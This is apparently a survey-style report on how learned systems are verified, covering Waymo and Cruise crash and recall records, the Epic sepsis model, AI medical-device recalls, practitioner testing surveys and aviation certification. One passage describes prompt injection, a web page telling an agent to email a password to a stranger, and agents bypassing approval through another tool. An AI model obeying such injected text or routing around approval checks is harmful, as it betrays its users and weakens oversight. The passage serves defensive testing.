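The reduction has held up as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites two studies by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*.

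These figures can be compared with a prediction Waymo made by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. On real streets, Waymo has had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers and 97% fewer involving a single vehicle, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This fits the simulations, since a careful driver can avoid running a red light but has less control over the car behind. However, the published categories don't show which car was in front, so the match doesn't prove the prediction was right.

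Deaths are still too rare to judge separately, so Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death in the RAND calculation. But that calculation used the death rate for all US roads, and Waymo's summary figures don't show whether any of the three serious crashes was fatal.

### Choosing whom to compare with

The human figures are estimates. Police reports miss roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

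Location has a larger effect. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco taxis with Phoenix drivers, the reduction in injury crashes would have been 66% instead of 90%. Waymo adjusts for where its taxis drive within each city but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

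The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Insurance claims give a check on the effect of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Nobody has published comparable data for sober, attentive drivers or for human taxi drivers.

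Waymo took part in much of this research and supplies the mileage on which every rate depends. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show how often crashes occur.

The miles also cover only some driving conditions. They exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow, and Quartz notes that Waymo drives only on roads it has mapped in advance.

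### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In September 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, reported that its taxis had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers would have had. On 2 October, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

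Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was supposed to move out of traffic. The woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

A checked property makes a car safe only under certain conditions, and two of them were not met. The perception software did not work as its makers intended, and the requirement to clear the road after a minor collision did not adequately account for a person under the car. A test could have confirmed that the taxi pulled over correctly after side impacts without revealing the danger. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

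Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of such a crash during a million miles of driving is therefore at most 10%, so the company's favourable statistics provided almost no evidence about this hazard. Engineers could easily have simulated the scenario if someone had thought of it.

The case also shows how much field data depends on honest reporting. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

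### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo taxis began driving past such buses after initially stopping, while children were still getting on or off. Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's taxi software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted the intentions of other road users differently. The new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a waiting taxi as blocking the school bus. This triggered the older feature, which had not changed, and the taxi drove on when it should have kept waiting.

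Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction on every taxi between 5 and 17 November. By then, the company had received 12 citations related to the fault, though no taxi had hit anyone.

In this case, the law clearly states the specification, and the new software no longer met it. Waymo evaluates every release against acceptance criteria, so this one presumably passed them.

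Violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district counted 19, and The Washington Times reports that five came after Waymo had told the district the software was fixed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. The taxi could behave safely only if the worker answered correctly, so the conditions of use did not match those assumed.

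In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had counted happened after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but the correction may still have helped. The faulty release had been on most taxis for only about two months, so later incidents had much longer to accumulate, in a growing fleet. Outsiders can't compare the rates because the regulator's public filing hides the counts. Waymo reports no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

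Waymo's crash statistics include none of these violations because none involved a collision. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record while its cars repeatedly do something that will eventually injure a child.

### Freeways, floods and gates

Waymo's taxis have had a similar problem on freeways. In April 2026, six in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between traffic cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway trips, updated the software and resumed them on 25 June.

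Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's taxis had 11 more incidents with closed lanes. California banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing incursions that continued "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and on 30 November it still had no final remedy (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). No one was hurt. A second recall, issued the same day as the first, covered taxis that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

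The system failed in construction zones because conditions there differed from those it had driven in before. Years of safe driving on city streets did not prepare it for freeway lanes that close overnight, and they could not have revealed the fault.

Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day, but every taxi runs much the same software, so failures can come in clusters. If serious crashes also clustered, the intervals in the crash table would be too narrow.

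The flood recall followed a single incident in April 2026, when an empty Waymo taxi detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping, which suggests that the specified response to a possible flood was inadequate. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads might flood. A restriction like this takes hours, while a software correction can take months.

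Collisions with gates and chains took longer to resolve. Waymo had already identified the problem when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, and the two eventually listed 16 collisions, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. In both cases, the system failed an undisputed requirement. New software reached the whole fleet in December 2024, but Waymo did not file the recall until May 2025, so anyone relying on recall notices would have learned of the fault only after it was fixed.

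In January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi showed appropriate caution for a street with a school at drop-off time. This is a matter of what the requirement should be (validation) as much as whether the taxi met it (verification).

### Old miles and new software

Software updates weaken field evidence because each mile shows only how the version that drove it behaved. The software in use before August 2025 did not have the school-bus fault, so no amount of earlier driving could have exposed it.

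Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. The faulty release shows how serious this limitation is. It was on most taxis for about eight weeks, and NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the release covered roughly 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 60 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 11, a difference large enough to measure.

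Even if the release had caused no serious injuries in 16 million miles, the 95% upper bound on its serious-injury rate would have been 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. A single serious-injury crash would have raised the bound to 0.30. Waymo can therefore replace a software version before there is enough field data to show whether it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

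Miles driven on older software still provide some evidence about the current version. The fleet drove more than a third of its total distance in the first half of 2026, so the pooled record is weighted towards recent software. The reduction in injuries has also stayed near 80% through many releases, which suggests that Waymo's process usually produces good ones. But this only supports confidence in the process, which didn't prevent the August release.

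### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many US hospitals, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

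*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluates a model that hundreds of hospitals had already adopted. The model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, it would have raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

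Much of the discrepancy came from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests and treatment, and the model's scores can reflect those orders. A warning has to come early to be useful, so the failure was mainly in the specification, which allowed a model to achieve a high AUC without giving doctors information they lacked.

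The conditions of use had also changed, since Epic had developed the model on data from three other health systems between 2013 and 2015. Michigan is only one hospital system, so results elsewhere may differ. In 2022, Epic released a revised version with a different definition of sepsis onset and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

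Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older product may never have had a rigorous clinical test either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public record and found clinical performance studies for half of the devices. For a quarter, the record explicitly stated that there were none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

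Devices without such studies seem to fail more often, but it is unclear how much of the difference the missing studies explain. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the usual share for 510(k) devices. Many of the devices were new, however, so any later recalls had not yet happened.

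*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. In a model that adjusted for such differences, a typical radiology product's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

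Recall records rarely show exactly which condition failed. Lee and colleagues classify 109 of the 182 events as diagnostic or measurement errors, meaning that the device did not perform as required. In the 2026 study, the most common complaint about recalled devices concerned how people used them, which suggests that the conditions of use differed from those the makers had assumed.

Under-reporting is probably a bigger problem with medical devices than with cars, because a missed tumour may look like an ordinary delay in diagnosis, while a crash leaves damage. Of the 43 recalled devices in the 2026 study, 22 had no matching problem report in either of the databases the researchers searched. The records also don't include the number of patients each device was used on, so nobody can calculate a failure rate like Waymo's.

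### Harm done while learning

Collecting evidence in the field puts people at more risk than other methods do, because they are present when the system fails. Waymo cites a RAND study, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument needs evidence that the first cars are better, and this evidence has to come from somewhere other than driverless miles. The argument also concerns total harm, but the people at risk from a new kind of failure, such as a road crew working behind cones, may not be the ones who benefit.

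Companies sensibly limit the danger by starting on easier roads and expanding gradually. But this means the early record comes from the conditions in which the system is most likely to do well. Waymo's experience on freeways is a reason to treat a system as new, with little history, after each expansion.

Hospitals can test a model more safely by running it on their own patients without showing anyone the alerts, then comparing the alerts with later diagnoses. This would have revealed the Epic model's misses before any doctor relied on it. Carmakers can only partly do the same, by running the software while a person drives. Once the driver does something the software would not have done, nobody can observe what the software's choice would have led to.

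## Surveys of practitioners: why verification is applied inconsistently

Most surveyed developers rely on people to read and judge a system's output. Their other checks vary from team to team, even when the systems are similar. Practitioners and researchers attribute this to causes ranging from vague requirements to tight deadlines, and the evidence supports some of these explanations much better than others.

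### What teams say they do

The largest study of a single company, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), took place at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 26 employees who were adding language models to products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories containing such work. They received 332 responses (less than 3%), and only 182 of those covered language models.

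In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported that evaluation took manual effort, 46.5% that teams chose their metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% that teams lacked proper ways to evaluate their systems or used them inconsistently. Only 29.6% had set up automatic evaluations that run on a schedule, which is routine for ordinary software.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) misquote two of these figures in *Results-Actionability Gap*. They write that Microsoft's teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original, 76.6% is a share of respondents, and 36.3% is the share who reported a problem.

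Teams that build agents also depend on human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 whose agents were in service or on trial. Only 31 people answered the question about how they evaluate their agents, and they could choose more than one method. Of these, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample.

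Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Fifteen had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real users.

The surveys seem to give conflicting results on how common it is to monitor systems in service. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, of whom 77% said they monitor their systems. About 47% do it mainly with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a combination of these. But an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues summarise, found that companies did not monitor most of their models in service.

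Both results could be true, because the newer survey counts people and the older one counts models. An engineer who monitors one important model may leave five others unmonitored. The newer survey also recruited 63 of its participants through social media and direct messages, and people who care about monitoring were probably more likely to reply.

### What their code contains

Developers may misremember what they do or make it sound better than it is. The tests in their code give a more direct record, although they don't show whether anyone runs them.

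Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agents in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*. At least 100 users had bookmarked each agent on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 61% |
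| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 50% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5% |

A conventional test might check that a program saves a user's settings, while a safety test might check that a browsing agent can't open a website its owner has blocked. Prompt injection is an attack that uses text in a web page or file to divert an agent from the user's instructions, for example by telling it to email a password to a stranger. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which untrusted text might lead the agent to take a sensitive action. Only eight projects in the collection had adversarial tests, so at least 37 of the 45 had none.

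Controls within a project can also be uneven. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent could perform similar actions in several ways. For example, if an agent can delete files with either a file tool or the command line, but the developer requires the user's approval only for the file tool, the agent can use the command line to delete files without approval. Dai and colleagues present these as situations that need review, not as confirmed weaknesses. Some developers may also keep further tests in private repositories.

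Machine-learning projects in general show the same unevenness. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the test code of 11 open-source projects, including software for self-driving, speech recognition and recommendations. Together, the projects tested 17 properties, but they tested only 20% to 30% of these often, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Tests of security and privacy were rare, at 2% in computer-vision projects and 0.5% in language projects.

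Some of this variation makes sense. Tests for bias were most common in recommendation systems, at 6%, and developers have more reason to check for bias in a program that recommends products to people than in one that transcribes speech for a single user. Leaving out security tests in software that strangers will use is harder to justify.

### Requirements nobody has agreed on

A team can't verify a system until it knows what counts as correct. One of Microsoft's interviewees said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments. Yet only 29.6% of survey respondents said a lack of specification was a problem, far fewer than said the same of manual work.

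The difficulty came up more often in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews with 19 people building products on language models. Thirteen struggled to define what to measure or what result would be good enough. At one company, engineers and product managers discovered they had been talking about completely different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the documents customers provided support an answer, because it was the measure people rejected least.

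Agents provide a useful comparison because they use much the same technology for different tasks. Programming teams can compile an agent's code and run tests on it within minutes. In the study by Pan and colleagues, a team that built an agent to help doctors obtain approval from insurers learned of some mistakes only when a patient's approval was delayed or someone lost money. Teams can test automatically when correct answers are quick to obtain, but turn to experts when answers are slow or disputed.

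Vague requirements don't explain all of the inconsistency. Few developers would dispute that an agent should not obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page, but only eight of the 157 agent projects had tests for this or similar attacks.

Even when a requirement is clear, teams may test it differently. Learned systems often give slightly different results from run to run, so developers may accept any answer within a chosen distance of the expected one. Openja and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 25% of the checks in deep-learning libraries used such tolerances. Two teams testing the same property can reach opposite verdicts if one accepts an error of 0.01 and the other only 0.001.

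### Methods that answer different questions

Developers also use different methods because they test for different properties. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), a study led by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test. The practitioners gave 128 answers, 70 of them distinct, which the researchers sorted into 44 properties.

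Accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of the answers. Speed, bias and the quality of the model's predictions in use followed at about 6% each, and respondents mentioned most of the other properties only once or twice. About four-fifths of the answers named something other than accuracy and related measures, although Lewis and colleagues describe accuracy's dominance as overwhelming. They asked, in effect, what people "do (or should)" test, so the answers mix what respondents test with what they think they should test.

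The length of the list matters more than the exact percentages, because no single method can establish that a model is accurate, fast, fair and resistant to attack. One team may be right to measure response times and another to search for adversarial inputs. The automotive engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* similarly thought that no single simulator suited every purpose.

Problems arise when people mistake one kind of test for another. A Microsoft employee described engineers who saw failures on a benchmark and thought they had to eliminate all of them, as they would with unit tests, which check small pieces of ordinary code. On a benchmark, 63 failures may be acceptable because they show the system's limits. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and treat a test of a strict requirement as a benchmark. If a braking system must never ignore the driver's brake pedal, a 99% pass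 rate on a test of that rule means the system has failed.

This explanation works for teams with different questions, but not for projects that face the same risk and differ only in whether they test for it.

### Whether informal checks are good enough

Twelve of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with "vibe checks", trying some prompts and judging whether the answers seemed right. Many described this work apologetically, as unscientific, but van der Maden and colleagues argue that it is a sensible adaptation to systems for which standard metrics often fail.

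They point out that these teams buy access to a general-purpose model and use it for something specific. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore little evidence that the model can, for example, write a good mathematics story for a particular child. One participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the company's own product. There may also be many good answers, and users may disagree about which ones are good. When one researcher tested a voice assistant for cars, the technical staff considered one response a bug, but the person using the assistant was delighted by it.

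Automated judging doesn't reliably solve this. Half of the Microsoft respondents had tried using a language model to score subjective qualities, and nearly all of those found it at least somewhat useful. But 65.6% reported that evaluations with language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts, which gives teams a good reason to keep a person involved.

The most original finding is that 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One participant asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product if scores were bad, but nobody answered.

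Part of the problem is that a bad answer might come from the wording of the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the temperature setting or the model itself. With five such components and three options for each, there are 243 combinations to test. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one component at a time, which takes only ten tests beyond the original but can miss a failure that occurs only when two particular settings are combined.

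A team has little reason to spend weeks producing a score that won't change anyone's decision. An informal check at least shows the developer an actual bad answer. It can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to specify. For example, a young Black woman told a chatbot's developers that it sounded patronising.

This is a good reason to start with informal checks, but a much weaker reason to release a product based on them. Trying a few prompts without seeing a failure is weak evidence of a low failure rate, especially if the prompts don't resemble what users will type. Another developer with different prompts or taste may reach the opposite conclusion. Eleven of the participants were trying to make their informal checks repeatable. One, who was developing a writing assistant, already ran the same prompts for each fictional character and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

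The interviews also can't show that informal checks lead to better products, since van der Maden and colleagues collected descriptions of the work and did not measure its results. The stakes also varied widely. A dull children's story does little harm, but one participant built software that transcribes medical conversations, where a single wrong word could reverse the meaning of a report.

Human review is safer when it continues after release. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in many of the interviewed companies the agent only suggested actions for an expert to approve. In those companies the reviewer is a safeguard as well as a tester, so the lack of a benchmark is less worrying than it would be for an agent that acts alone. But without a benchmark the company has no measured failure rate, which it would need before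 removing the reviewer.

### Difficult tools and missing skills

There is little direct evidence about who uses neural-network verifiers or why others don't. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes one team's experience. The team found the tools hard to install, partly because they depended on outdated software, and often had to convert its network and data to another format. It also struggled to choose which inputs the proof should cover. Most of the tools' examples were for networks that sort inputs into classes, so they were little help with networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

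The most closely related larger study is about ordinary code. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use deductive verification, in which engineers write a formal specification and then use software to help prove that a program meets it. The researchers excluded one interview because the participant lacked experience. The table shows how many of the other 29 participants raised each obstacle.

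| Obstacle | Participants (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Tools run slowly | 16 |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs need maintenance when code changes | 12 |
| Costs often outweigh benefits | 10 |

The order is only a rough guide, because someone who didn't mention a problem may still have it. The sample is also unusual. Of the 30 interviewees, 27 were students or senior researchers, and 17 had helped develop tools they used. Engineers who tried verification once and gave up might rank cost or poor tools first.

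Some of these obstacles are probably worse for neural networks. A small change to ordinary code may leave most of a proof intact, but after retraining a network, engineers would have to run the verifier again on the whole network. Other obstacles should be smaller, because much of the work in deductive verification is writing hints to guide the proof, while neural-network verifiers mostly search for a proof automatically.

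Missing skills also matter in less formal testing. One Microsoft engineer said that without a data scientist, the team didn't understand what was going wrong or how to fix it. In the Software Engineering Institute's survey, 12 of 22 respondents knew little or nothing about "quality attributes", the engineering term for properties such as reliability and speed. That result may partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary, since people can test response times without calling speed a quality attribute.

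Training alone seems unlikely to fix the problem. Naveed and colleagues found no relationship between practitioners' experience and how they monitored their systems, and some experienced practitioners still monitored by hand. About 31 participants described difficulties with monitoring, most commonly extra work and cost (40%), complicated set-up (31%) and connecting the tools to existing systems (21%). Several complained of false alarms, which can lead people to ignore real ones.

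About three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems reported problems in service, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal failures that other teams miss, or a bad failure may persuade a team to start monitoring. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Model builders cut off from the system

The people who build a model often don't know how it will be used. Lewis and colleagues explain that they may belong to a separate team or an outside contractor, and that nobody tells them the system's requirements. Suppose a contractor is asked only for an accurate pedestrian detector. A larger network might recognise more pedestrians but take half a second longer, during which a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 10 metres. Testing only for accuracy would favour the larger network, even though the delay makes it the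 worse choice for the car.

Lewis and colleagues rely on earlier research for this explanation, and their own survey did not measure how common the problem is. A separate interview study of 20 practitioners, summarised by Naveed and colleagues, provides some support. It found that people building models could be unaware of how much computing power would be available in service or how quickly the model had to respond. They also lacked the records of the model's behaviour that they needed to reproduce and correct errors.

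Privacy rules can also separate developers from users. Microsoft's engineers often can't read customers' conversations with its products, so they have to infer quality from signals such as how often people keep suggested text. Some teams have a language model review the conversations and report only a score. This protects customers, but the developers then depend on a model that many of them consider unreliable, and they can't check its scores against the original conversations.

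Lack of access to a model's weights also limits verification. In 17 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, teams used models whose suppliers keep the weights secret. A verifier needs the weights, so these teams couldn't use one even if it could handle a language model. They can only test the model, and the results may no longer hold after the supplier updates it. Some teams keep older models running because a newer one would break their agents.

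### Cost, deadlines and weak demand

Almost every study mentions the time, effort or money that verification takes. Companies in regulated fields told Pan and colleagues that they had spent months collecting and labelling test data. A company that adapts its agent to its clients may need a new benchmark for each client. In the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one participant described the response when an evaluation reveals problems late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Another said that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

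The consequences of failure matter as much as the cost of testing. When Brugger and colleagues asked where verification is worthwhile, 22 of 29 participants named critical software. Thirteen recommended combining verification with other methods, such as ordinary testing, or had done so. Applying verification inconsistently may therefore be a sensible way to spend money. For example, a company might prove properties of a collision-avoidance controller but check its holiday-booking chatbot by hand.

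Effort is a weaker explanation for the missing security tests in open-source agents. Writing a few prompt-injection tests takes far less work than a mathematical proof, and the tests matter because these agents can run commands and read passwords. Volunteers may still not have time to write them. But many of these developers had already written safety tests, so they may not have thought of prompt injection, or they may have assumed that another safeguard would stop it.

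Weak demand from customers and regulators is another plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge, while 17% ranked compliance first and 3% ranked governance first. The lower figures for compliance and governance could mean that regulators ask for little or that teams find the rules easy to meet. In the interviews on deductive verification, six people said it was hard to persuade non-experts that the method was worth using.

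Microsoft's internal rules suggest that requiring a practice can make teams follow it more consistently. Every team must get approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board before it releases a feature that uses a language model, and must apply again after a major change such as switching models. All the interviewed teams also released new features to a small group first, which is standard practice at the company. But fewer than a third of survey respondents had scheduled automatic evaluations, which the company left to each team. The comparison is imperfect because a company can enforce an approval more easily than good testing. Some staff also regarded the approval process as bureaucratic.

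Customers and regulators also have to make their demands specific enough for engineers to act on. Naveed and colleagues summarise ten interviews about safety-critical machine learning, in which practitioners said that requirements for checking systems in service were unclear and that safety standards lacked technical guidance on monitoring. None of the studies compares similar teams with and without a demanding customer or regulator, so we don't yet know how much of the inconsistency stronger rules would remove.

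## Certification projects and what the standards ask for

In certification, an authority or an independent assessor accepts evidence that a product is safe enough for its stated use. Very few teams have published such evidence for a learned component. Among those that have, one worked on an aircraft maintenance tool and another on SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system.

### Estimating the life of an aircraft bearing

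In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study of a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. Its aim was to find where formal methods could help developers meet EASA's objectives for learned systems.

The network reads measurements of a bearing's condition over a recent period. Collins also entered it in the annual verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe the three kinds of property the company proposed. Robustness limits how far the estimated life may move when between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity means that the estimated life should not go up when the measurements shift steadily by 5% to 20% in a way that indicates increasing wear. The if-then properties require the estimate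 to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For example, one might require an estimate of less than 100 hours for a bearing with very strong vibration.

Engineers would like robustness and monotonicity to hold for every input the network could receive. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced that goal with a set of local properties, each covering a small region around one point in the test data. They used a method that computes guaranteed bounds to try to prove each property, and a search by simulation to try to refute it. If neither succeeded, the property remained undecided.

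This leaves the space between the test points uncovered. Kirov and colleagues left it to later work to determine how well the local checks represent the global property. The project also relied on statistical methods to assess the quality of the data. A robust, monotonic estimate can still be wrong, and checking its accuracy requires records of bearings that have worn out.

EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger problems. The agency tried them on a kind of monitoring where errors are less serious. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that airlines can get maintenance credit for this monitoring only on tasks that don't affect safety. The paper also proposes an estimator whose structure should make it monotonic, which would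 leave less to verify, but nobody has yet run a solver on it.

Engineers must also tell the verifier which inputs can occur. In the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Collins engineer Liu points out that a counterexample outside the operating conditions is meaningless for certification. The usual shortcut is to take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and check every combination of values within those ranges. But air pressure and temperature both tend to fall as an aircraft climbs, so many combinations, such as very low pressure on a hot day at sea level, never occur.

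Liu proposes using the convex hull of the training data instead. This is the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between them, and current verifiers can handle it directly. It should remove many irrelevant counterexamples. But a rare, real combination of inputs may lie outside the hull if nobody recorded it, and the proof would not cover it.

A proof about the network may also leave out the program around it. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes engineers who used the verifier Marabou on the networks inside an algorithm for a space application. They could not verify the whole algorithm because its designers had not planned for that.

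### SMIRK's open safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, with the source code. They followed AMLAS, a University of York framework that runs from the system's hazards through requirements, data, training and verification to the installed component.

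Each stage has to justify the next. SMIRK must brake only when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so its detector must find pedestrians at certain distances. The training and test images must therefore show people at those distances, in the positions and light the system will encounter on a rural road. An outsider who thinks the data omit an important case can find where in the argument that case matters.

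For the verification stage, Borg and colleagues chose tests over proofs, as the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* allows. They found that both AMLAS and ISO 21448 gave only high-level guidance, so they had to work out the details themselves. The developers set the limit of 7% missed pedestrians, and no authority has approved it. The safety case applies only to a car in a simulator.

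Publication is still valuable because it lets other people repeat or challenge the work. Collins has also made part of its own project public. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the trained bearing networks with test data and example properties, so anyone with a verifier can check the networks.

### Proving what a controller does over time

Most proofs about neural networks cover a single output. A controller produces many outputs a second, and each one affects the next input. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence by combining the network with a mathematical model of the vehicle or machine it controls.

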